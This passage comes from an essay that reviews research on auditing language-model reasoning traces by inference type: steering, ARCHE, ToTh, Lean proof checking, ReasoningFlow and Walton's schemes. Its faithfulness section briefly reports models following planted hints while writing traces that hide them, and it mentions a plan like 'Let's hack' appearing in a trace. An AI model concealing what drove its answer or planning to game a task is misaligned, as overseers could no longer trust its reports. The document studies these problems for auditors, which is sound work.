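If the clusters in the hidden states reflected ways of reasoning, moving the model from one cluster towards another should change how it reasons. Sahoo and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model writes. They took questions the model had got wrong and pushed its states from the average for one type towards the average for another. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% after pushes of the same size in random directions.

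Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

> p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

A difference this large could easily be luck. But the test used at most 15 questions, so only a very large effect would have stood out. With 15, the comparison is between six correct answers and slightly under five. The result fits both a model with no separate processes and one whose separate processes this experiment was too small to detect.

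All of this comes from one fairly small model with its "thinking" mode turned off. Sahoo and colleagues turned it off so that differences in the style of the model's long reasoning wouldn't add another confound. The model still wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them, but an auditor of a current system would usually read the kind of long reasoning trace the experiment excluded.

A better experiment would borrow Rips's design. Researchers could give a model the same arguments in every run, and ask in some runs whether the conclusion must be true and in others whether it is plausible. Format and subject matter would be the same in both conditions. The probe might just detect the word "must", so the researchers would need to train it on some wordings of the question and test it on others. They would also need to show that steering the model along the direction the probe found changes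 which arguments the model accepts.

### Training on one type at a time

Another way to find out whether the types involve different abilities is to teach a model one of them and see whether it gets better at the others. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, did this with two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They chose one symbolic task for each type, so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge of the world:

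- **Deduction:** find truth values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true.
- **Induction:** predict the next number in a sequence that follows a repeating pattern.
- **Abduction:** start from goals and work backwards through logical rules to the truth values that would make them true.

Two larger models wrote worked solutions, and the two smaller models trained on them. Combining each larger model with each smaller model and each of four training methods gave 16 cases for each type.

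Training on deduction, which Cao and colleagues call a "universal donor", improved induction in 9 of the 16 cases and abduction in 9. Training on abduction improved deduction in only 4 cases and induction in 5. If all three types drew on the same ability in the same way, training on any of them should have helped with the others about equally.

Training Qwen3-8B on other types of reasoning had uneven effects on its deduction score. With a method that adds components to the network, training on deduction raised the score by about 12 points, to 92%. Training on induction, which used only number sequences, produced most of that gain, raising the score to 89%. After training on abduction, the score was about 75%, which seems to be lower than before training.

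This is some evidence against a completely uniform strategy, but it may reflect differences between the three tasks more than differences between the three types. Finding truth values that satisfy a formula often means trying some and checking them, so the "deduction" task would count as abductive under the rule that Yuan and colleagues used for Sudoku. In the "abduction" task, the model also has to find truth values that satisfy a set of formulas, and it doesn't have to judge which of several explanations is best. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task per type, which makes it impossible to tell whether a benefit comes from practice in deduction or with this kind of formula.

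The abduction training data were also much worse. Cao and colleagues removed responses of under 20 words, which for one teacher, Qwen3-30B, were empty or full of random text. That removed 19,872 of its 44,000 abductive solutions but only 554 of its 17,000 deductive ones. The other teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, answered 16% of the abductive test questions correctly, compared with 33% of the deductive ones. Cao and colleagues didn't remove solutions with wrong answers, so if Llama did no better on the training questions, about five in six of its abductive solutions in the training data were wrong. Abduction may have transferred poorly simply because the students learned from such bad examples.

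The students' scores followed the same order on more realistic questions, but the differences were small. Qwen3-8B's best average score was 70.1% after training on deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 58.7%, 57.6% and 56.8%.

Tasks that seem to call for one type of reasoning are more interesting for an auditor. *True Detective* consists of detective puzzles, which most people would call abductive. The models did best on it after training on deduction (26.2% for Llama and 44.5% for Qwen) and worst after training on abduction (21.5% and 38.6%). On αNLI, which Sahoo and colleagues used to represent abduction, the models consistently did better after training on induction than after training on abduction.

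Labelling a step by its kind of written argument doesn't show which ability a model lacks. If an audit found that most of a model's mistakes were in steps labelled "abduction", the obvious remedy would be to train it on abduction. In these results, that was the worst of the three choices for the detective puzzles, though better abductive examples might reverse this. A developer would have to try different kinds of training to find out which ability the model lacks.

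### Audits that don't need a faithful trace

Most research on faithfulness examines whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, without reference to types of inference. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the hint appears in its trace. Models have often followed such hints while writing an argument that leaves them out. In other experiments, researchers cut a trace short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. The results vary with the model and the task, and traces tend to affect the answer more when a problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down. Work by OpenAI and by Taylor and colleagues suggests that traces are becoming less dependable as models improve, so an auditor shouldn't assume that last year's results still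 apply to this year's model.

A correct label can mislead when the trace omits a hint that influenced the answer. If the model named the backup as the cause only because the engineer's question had mentioned it, "inference to the best explanation" would still be the right label for step 3. The auditor could test whether the comparison in that step affected the answer by asking again and mentioning the disk instead. If the model then names the disk and supports this with an equally tidy comparison, its answer probably follows the hint in the question, though both traces would carry the same label.

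Some audits judge only the written argument, so they don't depend on whether it describes the process behind the answer. Cao and colleagues discuss a test puzzle that doesn't settle whether Bonnie, a club member, is a student. A model they had trained wrote that it couldn't say definitively whether she performs in talent shows, then assumed that she is a student and answered that she does perform. Nothing in the puzzle supports that assumption, so the argument fails whether the assumption produced the answer or the model had settled on the answer beforehand.

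An unfaithful trace undermines such an audit more for some types of inference than for others, so distinguishing the three types is useful here. A valid deduction is the safest, because nothing the model left out can make it invalid, and the auditor only has to check the premises. A proposed hypothesis is nearly as safe, because its origin doesn't affect whether it is worth testing.

Inductions are harder to audit from the trace because their quality depends on how the model selected its cases, which is part of the process behind the answer. The model's statement that the backup started at 02:10 on each of the previous 30 nights may be true, but the model may also have seen that it started at irregular times throughout the month before. It could have stopped at 30 because that made a neat pattern. An auditor who read only the trace would pass the step, because the trace doesn't mention the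 earlier nights.

Inference to the best explanation has the same weakness. If the model came across the colleague's rebuild of the tables and left it out, the comparison with a failed disk looks better than it is. The auditor can compensate by checking the model's account against the full backup log in one case and the record of who was working on the database in the other. That takes access, time and enough knowledge of the system to think of looking there.

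Labeling the argument a model wrote doesn't tell an auditor how the model will behave in the next outage, because the model may not have used that argument. A more direct test is to change the evidence, for example by filling the log with disk errors, and see whether the model stops blaming the backup. A label can suggest which evidence to change, but the result depends on what the model does, so the auditor could run the same test on a model that wrote no trace.

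## Checking systems built on the three types

Several groups have built deduction, induction and abduction into software that checks or organises a model's reasoning. These systems also make the model do things that might help even without the three types, such as splitting an argument into steps, writing out the premises or getting a second opinion. To find out what the three types contribute, researchers would have to run a system with and without the labels and change nothing else.

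### ARCHE

ARCHE, which Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests whether a model can find the reasoning in a scientific text and label each step. They took the introductions of 70 articles that *Nature Communications* published in 2025, half from biology and half from the physical sciences. The test works like this:

1. GPT-4o breaks each introduction, and the abstracts of the works it cites, into short statements. There are more than 38,000 of these in total.
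2. The model under test arranges statements into a tree, in which premises point to conclusions and everything leads to the article's main research idea. The model can add statements that the scientists left unsaid.
3. The model gives each link from a premise to a conclusion one of six labels, which come in three pairs.
4. A script looks for structural faults, such as a statement that connects to nothing. If it finds any, the model has to repair the tree.
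5. Any step that still breaks the format rules counts as wrong. For the others, three models vote on whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

The pairs of labels are:

| Type | One premise | The other premise |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: a general principle | Case: an instance that falls under it |
| Induction | Common: a pattern across several cases | Case: a particular observation |
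| Abduction | Knowledge: a known fact or mechanism | Phenomenon: an observation that needs explaining |

A model's step accuracy is the share of its attempted steps that pass both the format check and the vote. The best of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, reached 41.4%, and the average was 28.3%. On a sample of steps, the judges' joint verdict matched the human annotators' verdict more than 88% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

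Li and colleagues conclude that the models "still lack a genuine grasp of reasoning itself". But they also report accuracy for well-formed steps alone, and those scores are much higher:

| Model | All steps | Well-formed steps only (lowest and highest of the three types) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 56.9–63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 74.0–87.1% |
| o3 | 35.6% | 40.0–57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 55.5–72.5% |

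We can use these figures to estimate how many steps broke the format rules. If about 60% of GPT-4o's well-formed steps were correct, and 15.8% of all its steps were, then about 0.158 / 0.60 = 26% of its steps were well formed. So out of 100 steps, roughly 74 broke the format rules, 10 failed the vote and 16 passed. For o3, the same calculation gives about 24 format failures and 40 failed votes. These estimates are rough, because they depend on how many steps of each type a model wrote, and the well-formed steps may have been the easier ones. Still, format clearly had a large effect on the ranking, since GPT-4o came last overall but had the second-highest accuracy on well-formed deductions.

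Li and colleagues count format failures as failures of reasoning, because they think the models can't grasp the structure of the three types. But their own sample of a bad tree suggests that a model can break the format without reasoning badly. The tree ends with three reasons for a research project: the world needs alternatives to capturing carbon dioxide from the air, seawater could absorb a lot of it, and certain solar-powered devices are suitable for converting it. The model concludes that developing such devices for use in seawater is a viable line of research. This argument is ordinary and not obviously bad, but the step breaks the format because the model labelled all three reasons "deduction-case" and gave no rule.

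Step 3 of the outage trace wouldn't fit either. It has two observations to explain (the silence and the clean log) and two pieces of knowledge (what a table lock would do and what a failed disk would do), but ARCHE's instructions allow only one of each. A model could make the step fit by merging premises or adding intermediate steps, but the format doesn't require a rival explanation. The step would therefore be easier to format if the model left out the failed disk, even though the comparison with the disk is what makes the step a reasonable inference to the best explanation.

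A tree can also follow every rule and still have odd labels. Li and colleagues give a better example, about crystals that move when light hits them. One of its inductions starts from two premises. Many kinds of crystal move under light, but the only two crystals of a certain family that changed completely under light did not move. It concludes that exploring more of that family is "likely to yield the missing combination". If we read this as an induction from observed cases, the two crystals count against the conclusion. The tree's last step is labelled "abduction", but it proposes a crystal for use in a device and doesn't explain anything. Under ARCHE's instructions, the model has to end with a research idea or method, so many trees will end in a practical argument, which none of the three types fits well.

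The judges' accuracy doesn't help with this problem, because they voted on whether a conclusion follows, not on whether another label would have been better. All the judges were also among the ten models being tested. If one judge failed to respond and the other two disagreed, the step counted as correct.

Li and colleagues didn't run ARCHE without the labels, so their results show how well models can use the labels but not whether the labels help anyone find bad reasoning. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could have the same models build the same trees with every link marked only "premise", plant errors in both versions, and compare how many the judges catch in each.

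### Gilda and Gilda's protocol

Gilda and Gilda use the three types as stages of testing. In their example, the abduction stage is a model's proposal that a search system would find better answers if it could read 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once instead of 4,000. In the deduction stage, the software compares the proposal with what the users have already established and finds an earlier result that accuracy stops improving beyond 16,000 tokens. The proposal is therefore narrowed to questions that require combining several documents. In the induction stage, a test on new documents supports the narrower claim. Someone or something other than the model has to approve the final decision, so that the model can't raise the status of its own guesses.

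For a chain of steps with reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, the protocol's weakest-support rule is:

> reliability of the conclusion ≤ min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

In practice the software usually takes the minimum itself. For a chain of three steps with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, this gives 0.7. Multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If we treat the numbers as probabilities that each step is right, which answer is correct depends on how the errors overlap. Out of 100 such chains, 10 have an error in the first step, 20 in the second and 30 in the third:

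| How the errors overlap | Chains with no error |
|---|---|
| As much as possible: the 10 are among the 20, and the 20 are among the 30 | 70 |
| By chance: the errors are independent | About 50 |
| Not at all: no chain has two errors | 40 |

The minimum is therefore right only in the most favourable case, which could arise if one misunderstanding caused all the errors. Multiplication is right if the errors are independent, or if each number is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are.

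The difference between the minimum and the product grows with the length of the chain. If ten steps each score 0.9, the minimum is 0.9 but the product is about 0.35. An auditor who used the minimum would give this ten-step diagnosis the same score as a single step, even though it has many more places to go wrong.

Gilda and Gilda can defend their rule, which they take from possibilistic logic. Numbers in that system represent degrees of certainty rather than probabilities, and a chain of inferences is exactly as certain as its least certain part, so taking the minimum is correct. But a score of 0.7 then doesn't mean that 70% of such conclusions are true, and an engineer deciding whether to act on a diagnosis would probably want to know what percentage are.

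Neither calculation gives the probability that the conclusion is true, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. They also don't suit separate pieces of evidence for the same claim. Suppose the lock log and a colleague's account each support the table lock with a reliability of 0.7. Having both should make an engineer more confident, but the minimum stays at 0.7 and the product falls to 0.49. For reviews of quality, Gilda and Gilda let scores reinforce each other with a formula that would give 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.91. This is sensible, but it breaks their own rule because the result is higher than either score.

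They also cite *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) as direct evidence that the weakest step limits a chain's reliability. Jacovi and colleagues built a set of labelled reasoning chains for testing automatic checkers. They defined a chain as correct if every step is correct, but didn't measure how the weakest step affects reliability.

Jacovi and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a chain of reasoning was correct, either in a single verdict or by checking each step separately. Checking the steps separately raised GPT-3's score from 35.6 to 71.9, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect chains. The models are old, but the result shows that dividing up a chain can help a great deal without Peirce's types. The study sorted steps only into those that state a fact, those that draw an inference, and those that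 do both.

Gilda and Gilda's worked example shows how little their labels contribute to the result. A model argues that (1) Python can't truly run threads in parallel, so (2) threads don't speed up heavy computation, so (3) all Python programs should use several processes instead. The steps score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, and the conclusion gets the lowest score, 0.40. Gilda and Gilda point out that the average, 0.73, would have hidden the weak third step. Multiplying the scores would also have exposed it, giving 0.32. But the third step scores 0.40 only because someone noticed that it overgeneralises, since many programs spend their time waiting rather than computing. Someone has to make that judgement before the rule can apply it to the conclusion.

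Gilda and Gilda ran 100 kinds of automatic check on their software, each on more than 100,000 random cases. The checks showed that the program follows its own rules, but didn't test whether its scores match how often claims turn out to be true. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that the reliability ceilings for the three stages are uncalibrated defaults. In an early trial with GPT-4o on machine-learning tasks, they saw fewer execution errors, but the trial tested the whole protocol rather than the three types alone. Every score would be the same if the stages were renamed "proposed", "checked" and "tested". Any benefit would therefore come from making claims pass through stages, which an auditor could do without classifying inferences.

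### An agent for each type

ToTh, the system in *Theorem-of-Thought*, answers each question three times, once with each type of reasoning. The answers come from three copies of one model, whose instructions differ only in the word that names the type of reasoning. A smaller model then gives each link between neighbouring steps a score of 0.95 if the earlier step entails the later one, 0.10 if it contradicts it, and 0.60 if it does neither. ToTh uses these scores to calculate a confidence value for each step, and chooses the answer whose steps have the best combination of high confidence and low uncertainty.

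ToTh prompts each agent to reason in a particular style but doesn't check whether the agent did. It also scores all three agents' answers by the same standard, which suits only deduction. A valid deduction would get 0.95, but the main link in a good induction would normally get 0.60 because a good induction doesn't entail its conclusion.

The calculation also has a strange effect. If p is the confidence in one step and θ is the number for the link, the confidence in the next step is:

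> pθ / (pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ))

Confidence starts at 0.5 for the first step. Suppose each later step neither follows from the one before nor contradicts it, so every link gets 0.60. Confidence then rises to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77 over the next three steps. A string of unrelated remarks therefore gets a higher confidence score as it gets longer, whereas under Gilda and Gilda's rule adding steps can never make a chain more reliable.

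ToTh improved some scores. With Mistral-7B, a small model, it solved 70% of puzzles about which of three people are lying, compared with 41% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. On puzzles with five statements, it solved 43%, slightly below the 46% for a method that explores several ways of starting an answer. These puzzles and the other test, which was arithmetic, consist of deductive problems, so they measure little of what the abductive and inductive agents are good for.

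ToTh's gain could come from choosing among three attempts. A method that took the most common of 20 answers solved only 48% of the three-statement puzzles, which is some evidence against this, but that method also chooses between answers differently. A proper test would generate three answers with the same ordinary prompt and select one with ToTh's scoring. Another would replace "abductive", "deductive" and "inductive" with words like "careful", "brief" and "sceptical". If ToTh did just as well with these words, its benefit would come from variety and selection rather than from the three types of reasoning.

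### Proof checkers

Software can check deductions very reliably without any labels. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks them. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer usually checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Anyone who submits a proof to Lean is presenting all of it as deduction, so nobody has to work out whether a step is meant as deduction, induction or abduction. If a step is invalid, Lean rejects the proof.

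In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written for the proof checker Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. No person could realistically check the whole proof by hand. Lean checked it without needing any labels for types of inference.

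Gilda and Gilda cap the reliability of formal proofs at 99%, because a proof checker can itself contain mistakes. This is a reasonable precaution. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the checker accept any theorem, even a false one.

A more common problem is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of someone who writes Fermat's theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Being unable to prove it would at least alert its author, whereas a statement that is too weak can be proved without revealing the mistake. Of 290 results that OpenAI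 released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, which experts have checked. Such a comparison isn't always possible. The company Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a central result of algebra, using about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports no known claim by anyone to have checked all the important ones. It describes the proof's success as the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a proof would probably have failed if they were wrong. That is an inference to the best explanation, so even here the auditor can't rely on deduction alone.

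Translating a trace into Lean creates another problem for an auditor, because the translator may correct mistakes in the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. An auditor who saw only that result would have passed a faulty trace.

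The same thing can happen without any error in the original. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version, and found that some intermediate results were weaker in Lean and had different proofs. They say only that Lean hasn't checked the written argument, not that the argument is wrong. A related danger is that a model that has read a trace may leave out a condition that the trace violates. In VeryTrace, Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model extract the facts and conditions from the question before it sees the trace.

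An auditor could translate step 1 of the outage trace into Lean, which would confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises but not that the database was silent until 02:40. Steps 2 and 3 would fail as written. A label could be useful here, because the failure alone doesn't show whether a step was a faulty proof or wasn't intended as one. Adding the premise that the backup starts at 02:10 every night would make step 2 pass, but Lean wouldn't check whether that premise is true.

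## Other ways to label reasoning steps

Everything in a Lean proof is meant as deduction, and ARCHE's trees contain only premises and conclusions. An ordinary reasoning trace also contains plans, doubts, restatements and abandoned attempts. Several groups have designed labels that cover these. The labels mostly describe what a piece of text does in the trace, not how premises support a conclusion.

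### Moves that are not inferences

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) labelled 30 traces by hand. The traces were from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, working on maths, physics and chemistry problems. In one trace, the model calculates that an observer will hear a frequency of 1,000 Hz. It then writes three things that are not inferences: a question about whether that is correct, a remark that there might be more to it "because of relativity", and a plan to double-check the formula.

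An average trace had 44 pieces, each usually a clause or a sentence:

| Kind of piece | Share of pieces |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 43.9% |
| Planning | 24.0% |
| Fact the model recalled | 11.9% |
| Restatement | 11.5% |
| Reflection, such as an expression of doubt | 4.9% |
| Example | 2.4% |
| Assumption | 1.4% |

Facts and restatements often serve as premises, so an auditor who labels whole inferences would cover many of them. Planning and reflection make up almost 29% of the pieces, and none of the three types describes them. This gap is serious because a model would write an unapproved strategy, such as "Let's hack", in a plan.

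Software that treats every piece of reasoning as an inference also raises false alarms. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same scheme, reports on a model trained to find wrong steps in mathematics. Between 24% and 51% of the errors it flagged were in planning or reflection, which can't be logically wrong. Assumptions cause similar trouble. A proof by contradiction supposes something false on purpose, and a checker would be wrong to mark that supposition as an error.

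### Labelling pieces and the links between them

The 2026 version of ReasoningFlow turns a reasoning trace into a graph, with eight labels for the pieces of the trace and 14 for the links between them. An "infer" link runs from a premise to its conclusion, and an "execute" link runs from a plan to the step that carries it out. A "backtrack" link joins a plan to the alternative that replaced it, and an "attack" link joins a claim to a later piece that contradicts or corrects it.

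To test the scheme, two people independently labelled each of 31 traces. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the pieces and 0.919 for the links, above the 0.800 that Krippendorff asks for. The conditions favoured agreement, though. The annotators were authors of the paper, the traces all came from one model solving maths and science problems, and one author had already divided every trace into pieces. Having the pieces already marked probably raised agreement a lot. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in fifty legal submissions and gave the same number for only one of them, because one assistant had a coarser idea of what counts as a single argument. Their kappas for argument type were between 0.42 and 0.49.

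ReasoningFlow's annotators also didn't have to make the hardest choice, which is whether an inference is deductive, inductive or abductive. The label "Reasoning" covers all three, so the high alphas show that people can agree on which pieces are inferences, but not whether they could agree on the type. Most of the disagreements about pieces were over the easier question of whether a piece was an inference at all. For example, one annotator labelled a sentence that proposed using the midpoint formula "Reasoning", and another labelled it "Planning".

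Lee and colleagues considered dividing the "infer" link into five relations from linguistics, such as cause and summary, but decided against it partly because the procedure for checking an inference would be the same for all five. If that were also true of deduction, induction and abduction, labelling steps by type would save an auditor no work. It may be nearly true of mathematics, where a checker only has to test whether each step follows from its premises. But a checker that applied only this test to the thirty punctual backups could reject a reasonable induction, or pass it without examining the sample.

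The graph does show which errors lead to a wrong answer. Google's Gemini models labelled 1,260 traces, and another Gemini model judged whether the inferences in the maths and science traces were correct. In the traces from models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% were connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. An auditor who gave every faulty inference equal weight would spend most of their time on errors unconnected to the final answer.

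These percentages are approximate. People reviewed 153 of the flagged errors and found that about a fifth were not errors. The best Gemini model also had an F1 score of only 0.65 for finding and labelling links, where 1 is perfect and both missed and spurious links lower the score. The links also describe the text rather than the model's computation. Lee and colleagues compared them with a measure of how much hiding one step from the model changes its predictions for a later one. That measure was not much better at predicting the links than choosing the nearest pieces.

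Labels for what a step does can also mislead about its influence. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into 13 types, such as recalling a definition and verifying a result. The researchers asked models for their current best answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the models could give the right answer after about a third of the steps, on average. From then on, they restated the problem less and wrote more verification. The researchers use this shift to stop models early, which cuts the text by 20–50% with similar accuracy on standard tests. An auditor might conclude that much of the apparent checking in a trace comes after the model could already give the answer.

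### Labels for scientific inquiry

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents in eight scientific domains. Some domains only required the agents to carry out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required them to identify something unknown, such as the ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier.

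The labels are hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment (an interpretation of a result), update and commitment. In the actual labelling instructions, an update is a link from one hypothesis to its revision, and the other five label pieces of the trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, and software then searched the resulting graphs for patterns. An "untested claim", for example, is a hypothesis with no link to any test. The main results were:

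| Pattern | Share of traces containing it |
|---|---|
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% |
| Evidence collected but not used | 68% |
| Evidence observed first, then a hypothesis formed | 65% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Someone labelling these traces with the three types would have found plenty of abduction, since most traces contain a hypothesis formed from evidence. But the traces often lack the testing and revision that should follow, and a labeller can't assign a type to a missing step.

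The figures for faults sound worse than they are. One unused result is enough to put a trace among the 68% that left evidence unused. If an agent made ten observations per trace and had a 10% chance of leaving each one unused, about 65% of its traces would contain the fault (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Claude tended to make more tool calls than GPT-OSS-120B, which may be why it left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35%, despite being the best performer. The instructions also require everything a tool returns to be labelled "evidence", which could include a message that a file has been saved. That would help explain why the rate was highest, at 82%, in the domains where agents only carried out procedures. Failing to revise a hypothesis isn't always a fault either, because the agent's first hypothesis may be right.

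Some of the published numbers also conflict. The text of an appendix reports a revision after contrary evidence in 4% of Claude's traces, but the table in the same appendix lists 41%.

#### What the experts agreed on

Ríos-García and colleagues checked the labels on 25 traces with three experts and report 92.6% agreement, a kappa of 0.067 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.853. These describe the same judgements. The experts did not label the traces from scratch. They reviewed labels that Claude had proposed, and nearly always marked them correct. A dominant verdict pushes kappa down by raising the agreement expected by chance, which the prevalence-adjusted version instead fixes at half:

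> 2 × 0.926 − 1 ≈ 0.85

This shows that the experts seldom disagreed, but not how little they agreed about which labels were wrong. The published percentages imply that one expert rejected about 95 of some 975 proposed labels and links, and another rejected about five. These two experts had no rejections in common. In four of the six comparisons between pairs of experts, kappa was slightly below zero.

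So the experts usually accepted Claude's labels, which is weaker agreement than choosing the same labels independently. Results from Lee and colleagues roughly show the difference. The best Gemini model scored 0.65 against links that people had drawn from scratch. When a person instead corrected the automatic links, those links scored 0.87 against the corrected version. The two tests used different traces, but an auditor should expect reviewers to accept many labels that they wouldn't have chosen.

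### Scoring a whole trace

*AbductionBench* has thirteen descriptors, including a score for whether a step goes from evidence to explanation. Others record how many of the observations appear in a trace, how thoroughly the model compares hypotheses, when it settles on an answer and whether it leaves a contradiction unresolved. A language model assigns all the scores. The researchers read samples of its output and revised its instructions, but didn't measure its accuracy systematically.

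The descriptors differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Across three models, traces with correct answers covered more of the observations than traces with incorrect answers (0.72 against 0.61) and compared candidates more thoroughly (0.62 against 0.52). Their direction scores were almost the same (0.70 against 0.69), although direction is the descriptor closest to the label "abduction". Incorrect traces had more unresolved contradictions from the first few steps onward, which makes these the earliest warning sign. Two other descriptors separated right answers from wrong ones even better, but both use the correct answer, which an auditor of a live system usually doesn't have.

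*AbductionBench* also tested whether models revise a hypothesis. Eight models received evidence about malicious computer activity in four to six instalments and, after each one, named the group responsible. In 314 of 400 runs (78.5%), the model gave the same name every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from a right one to a wrong one.

A correct first guess can't be the main reason the answers stayed the same here. The final answer was right in only 79 runs, so at least 242 of the 314 unchanging answers were wrong. The models may still have had no better candidate. The smallest model changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never gave the right group, so changing answers more often isn't enough. An auditor could find this failure by comparing successive answers, without labelling any reasoning steps.

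### Walton's argument schemes

Walton's argument schemes classify inferences much more finely than deduction, induction and abduction do, and each scheme has its own critical questions. For an argument from positive consequences, the list in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) has questions about whether the good consequences are likely and whether bad ones outweigh them. Labelling a step with a scheme therefore also determines how to test it, and the argument for auditing by type depends on labels that do this.

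The schemes also cover arguments about what to do. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) selects thirteen schemes for moral reasoning, including arguments from values, consequences, an established rule and analogy. An auditor could use one of these to label the argument for restoring yesterday's version of the shop's software, which doesn't fit deduction, induction or abduction.

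Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. For each response, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the main scheme and rewrote its critical questions to fit the dilemma. The model that had given the response then answered the questions. Two judge models used Govier's criteria to score each defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and together sufficient to support the conclusion. The models generally defended their responses well, and failed mostly because their reasons weren't sufficient.

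The procedure labelled the reasoning before each verdict separately from the justification the model gave afterwards. For every model with readable reasoning, the schemes in the reasoning and the justification differed in at least 20% of dilemmas. An audit of the justification alone may therefore misidentify how the model reasoned before its verdict. But a single model labelled all the schemes, so some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent labelling. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was only the provider's summary.

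A model's answers to critical questions are also new text. Good answers show that the model can defend the argument, but it might do that even if it had overlooked the problem the first time. In the outage, the engineers could answer most of the questions themselves from the logs.

A long list has drawbacks too. If none of the thirteen schemes fitted, Claude chose from about forty-five more. Some of those came without critical questions, so the auditor has no test for the steps labelled with them.

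### One trace under three sets of labels

Suppose a model investigating the shop's outage produces this trace, in which lines 2 and 3 come from its tools:

> 1. I'll open the lock log and the record of backup times.
> 2. The lock log has no entries for last night.
> 3. The backup record lists two nights, and the backup took half an hour on each.
> 4. So the backup always takes half an hour.
> 5. The database was silent for half an hour after the backup started. A backup that locked the tables would explain this, so the backup locked the tables.
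> 6. Switching the backup off will prevent another outage, so the engineers should do it.

| Line | Three types | Labels for scientific inquiry | Walton's schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Test | None |
| 2 | None | Evidence, not used | None |
| 3 | None | Evidence | None |
| 4 | Induction | Judgment | Argument from example |
| 5 | Abduction (inference to the best explanation) | Hypothesis, never tested | Abductive argument |
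| 6 | None fits | Commitment | Argument from positive consequences |

Line 4 generalises from two nights. Labelling it "induction" prompts the auditor to check the sample size, and Walton's questions about an argument from example include whether the cases are typical. Under the labels for scientific inquiry, line 4 is a judgment backed by evidence, so nothing looks wrong with it.

The empty lock log is a more serious problem, because a lock should have left an entry. It is easiest to find with the inquiry labels, because line 2, which reports it, has no link to anything later. Software can flag that without knowing what a lock log is, but it would also flag an irrelevant tool message, and someone who knows databases would have to tell the two apart. An auditor who labelled line 5 "abduction" should also ask which evidence the hypothesis fails to explain, but to answer, the auditor would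 have to notice a line that has no label.

In line 5, the model considers no explanation other than the table lock. Both the label "abduction" and Walton's abductive scheme prompt the auditor to look for alternatives, so Walton's longer list adds little here. It adds more at line 6, where the auditor who asks its question about bad consequences finds that the shop would be left without backups. Classifying the step as deduction, induction or abduction gives no reason to ask this question, and the inquiry labels record only that the model has committed itself.

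The trace was invented to contain these faults, so the comparison doesn't indicate how often each set of labels would miss one in practice.

### What the three types offer

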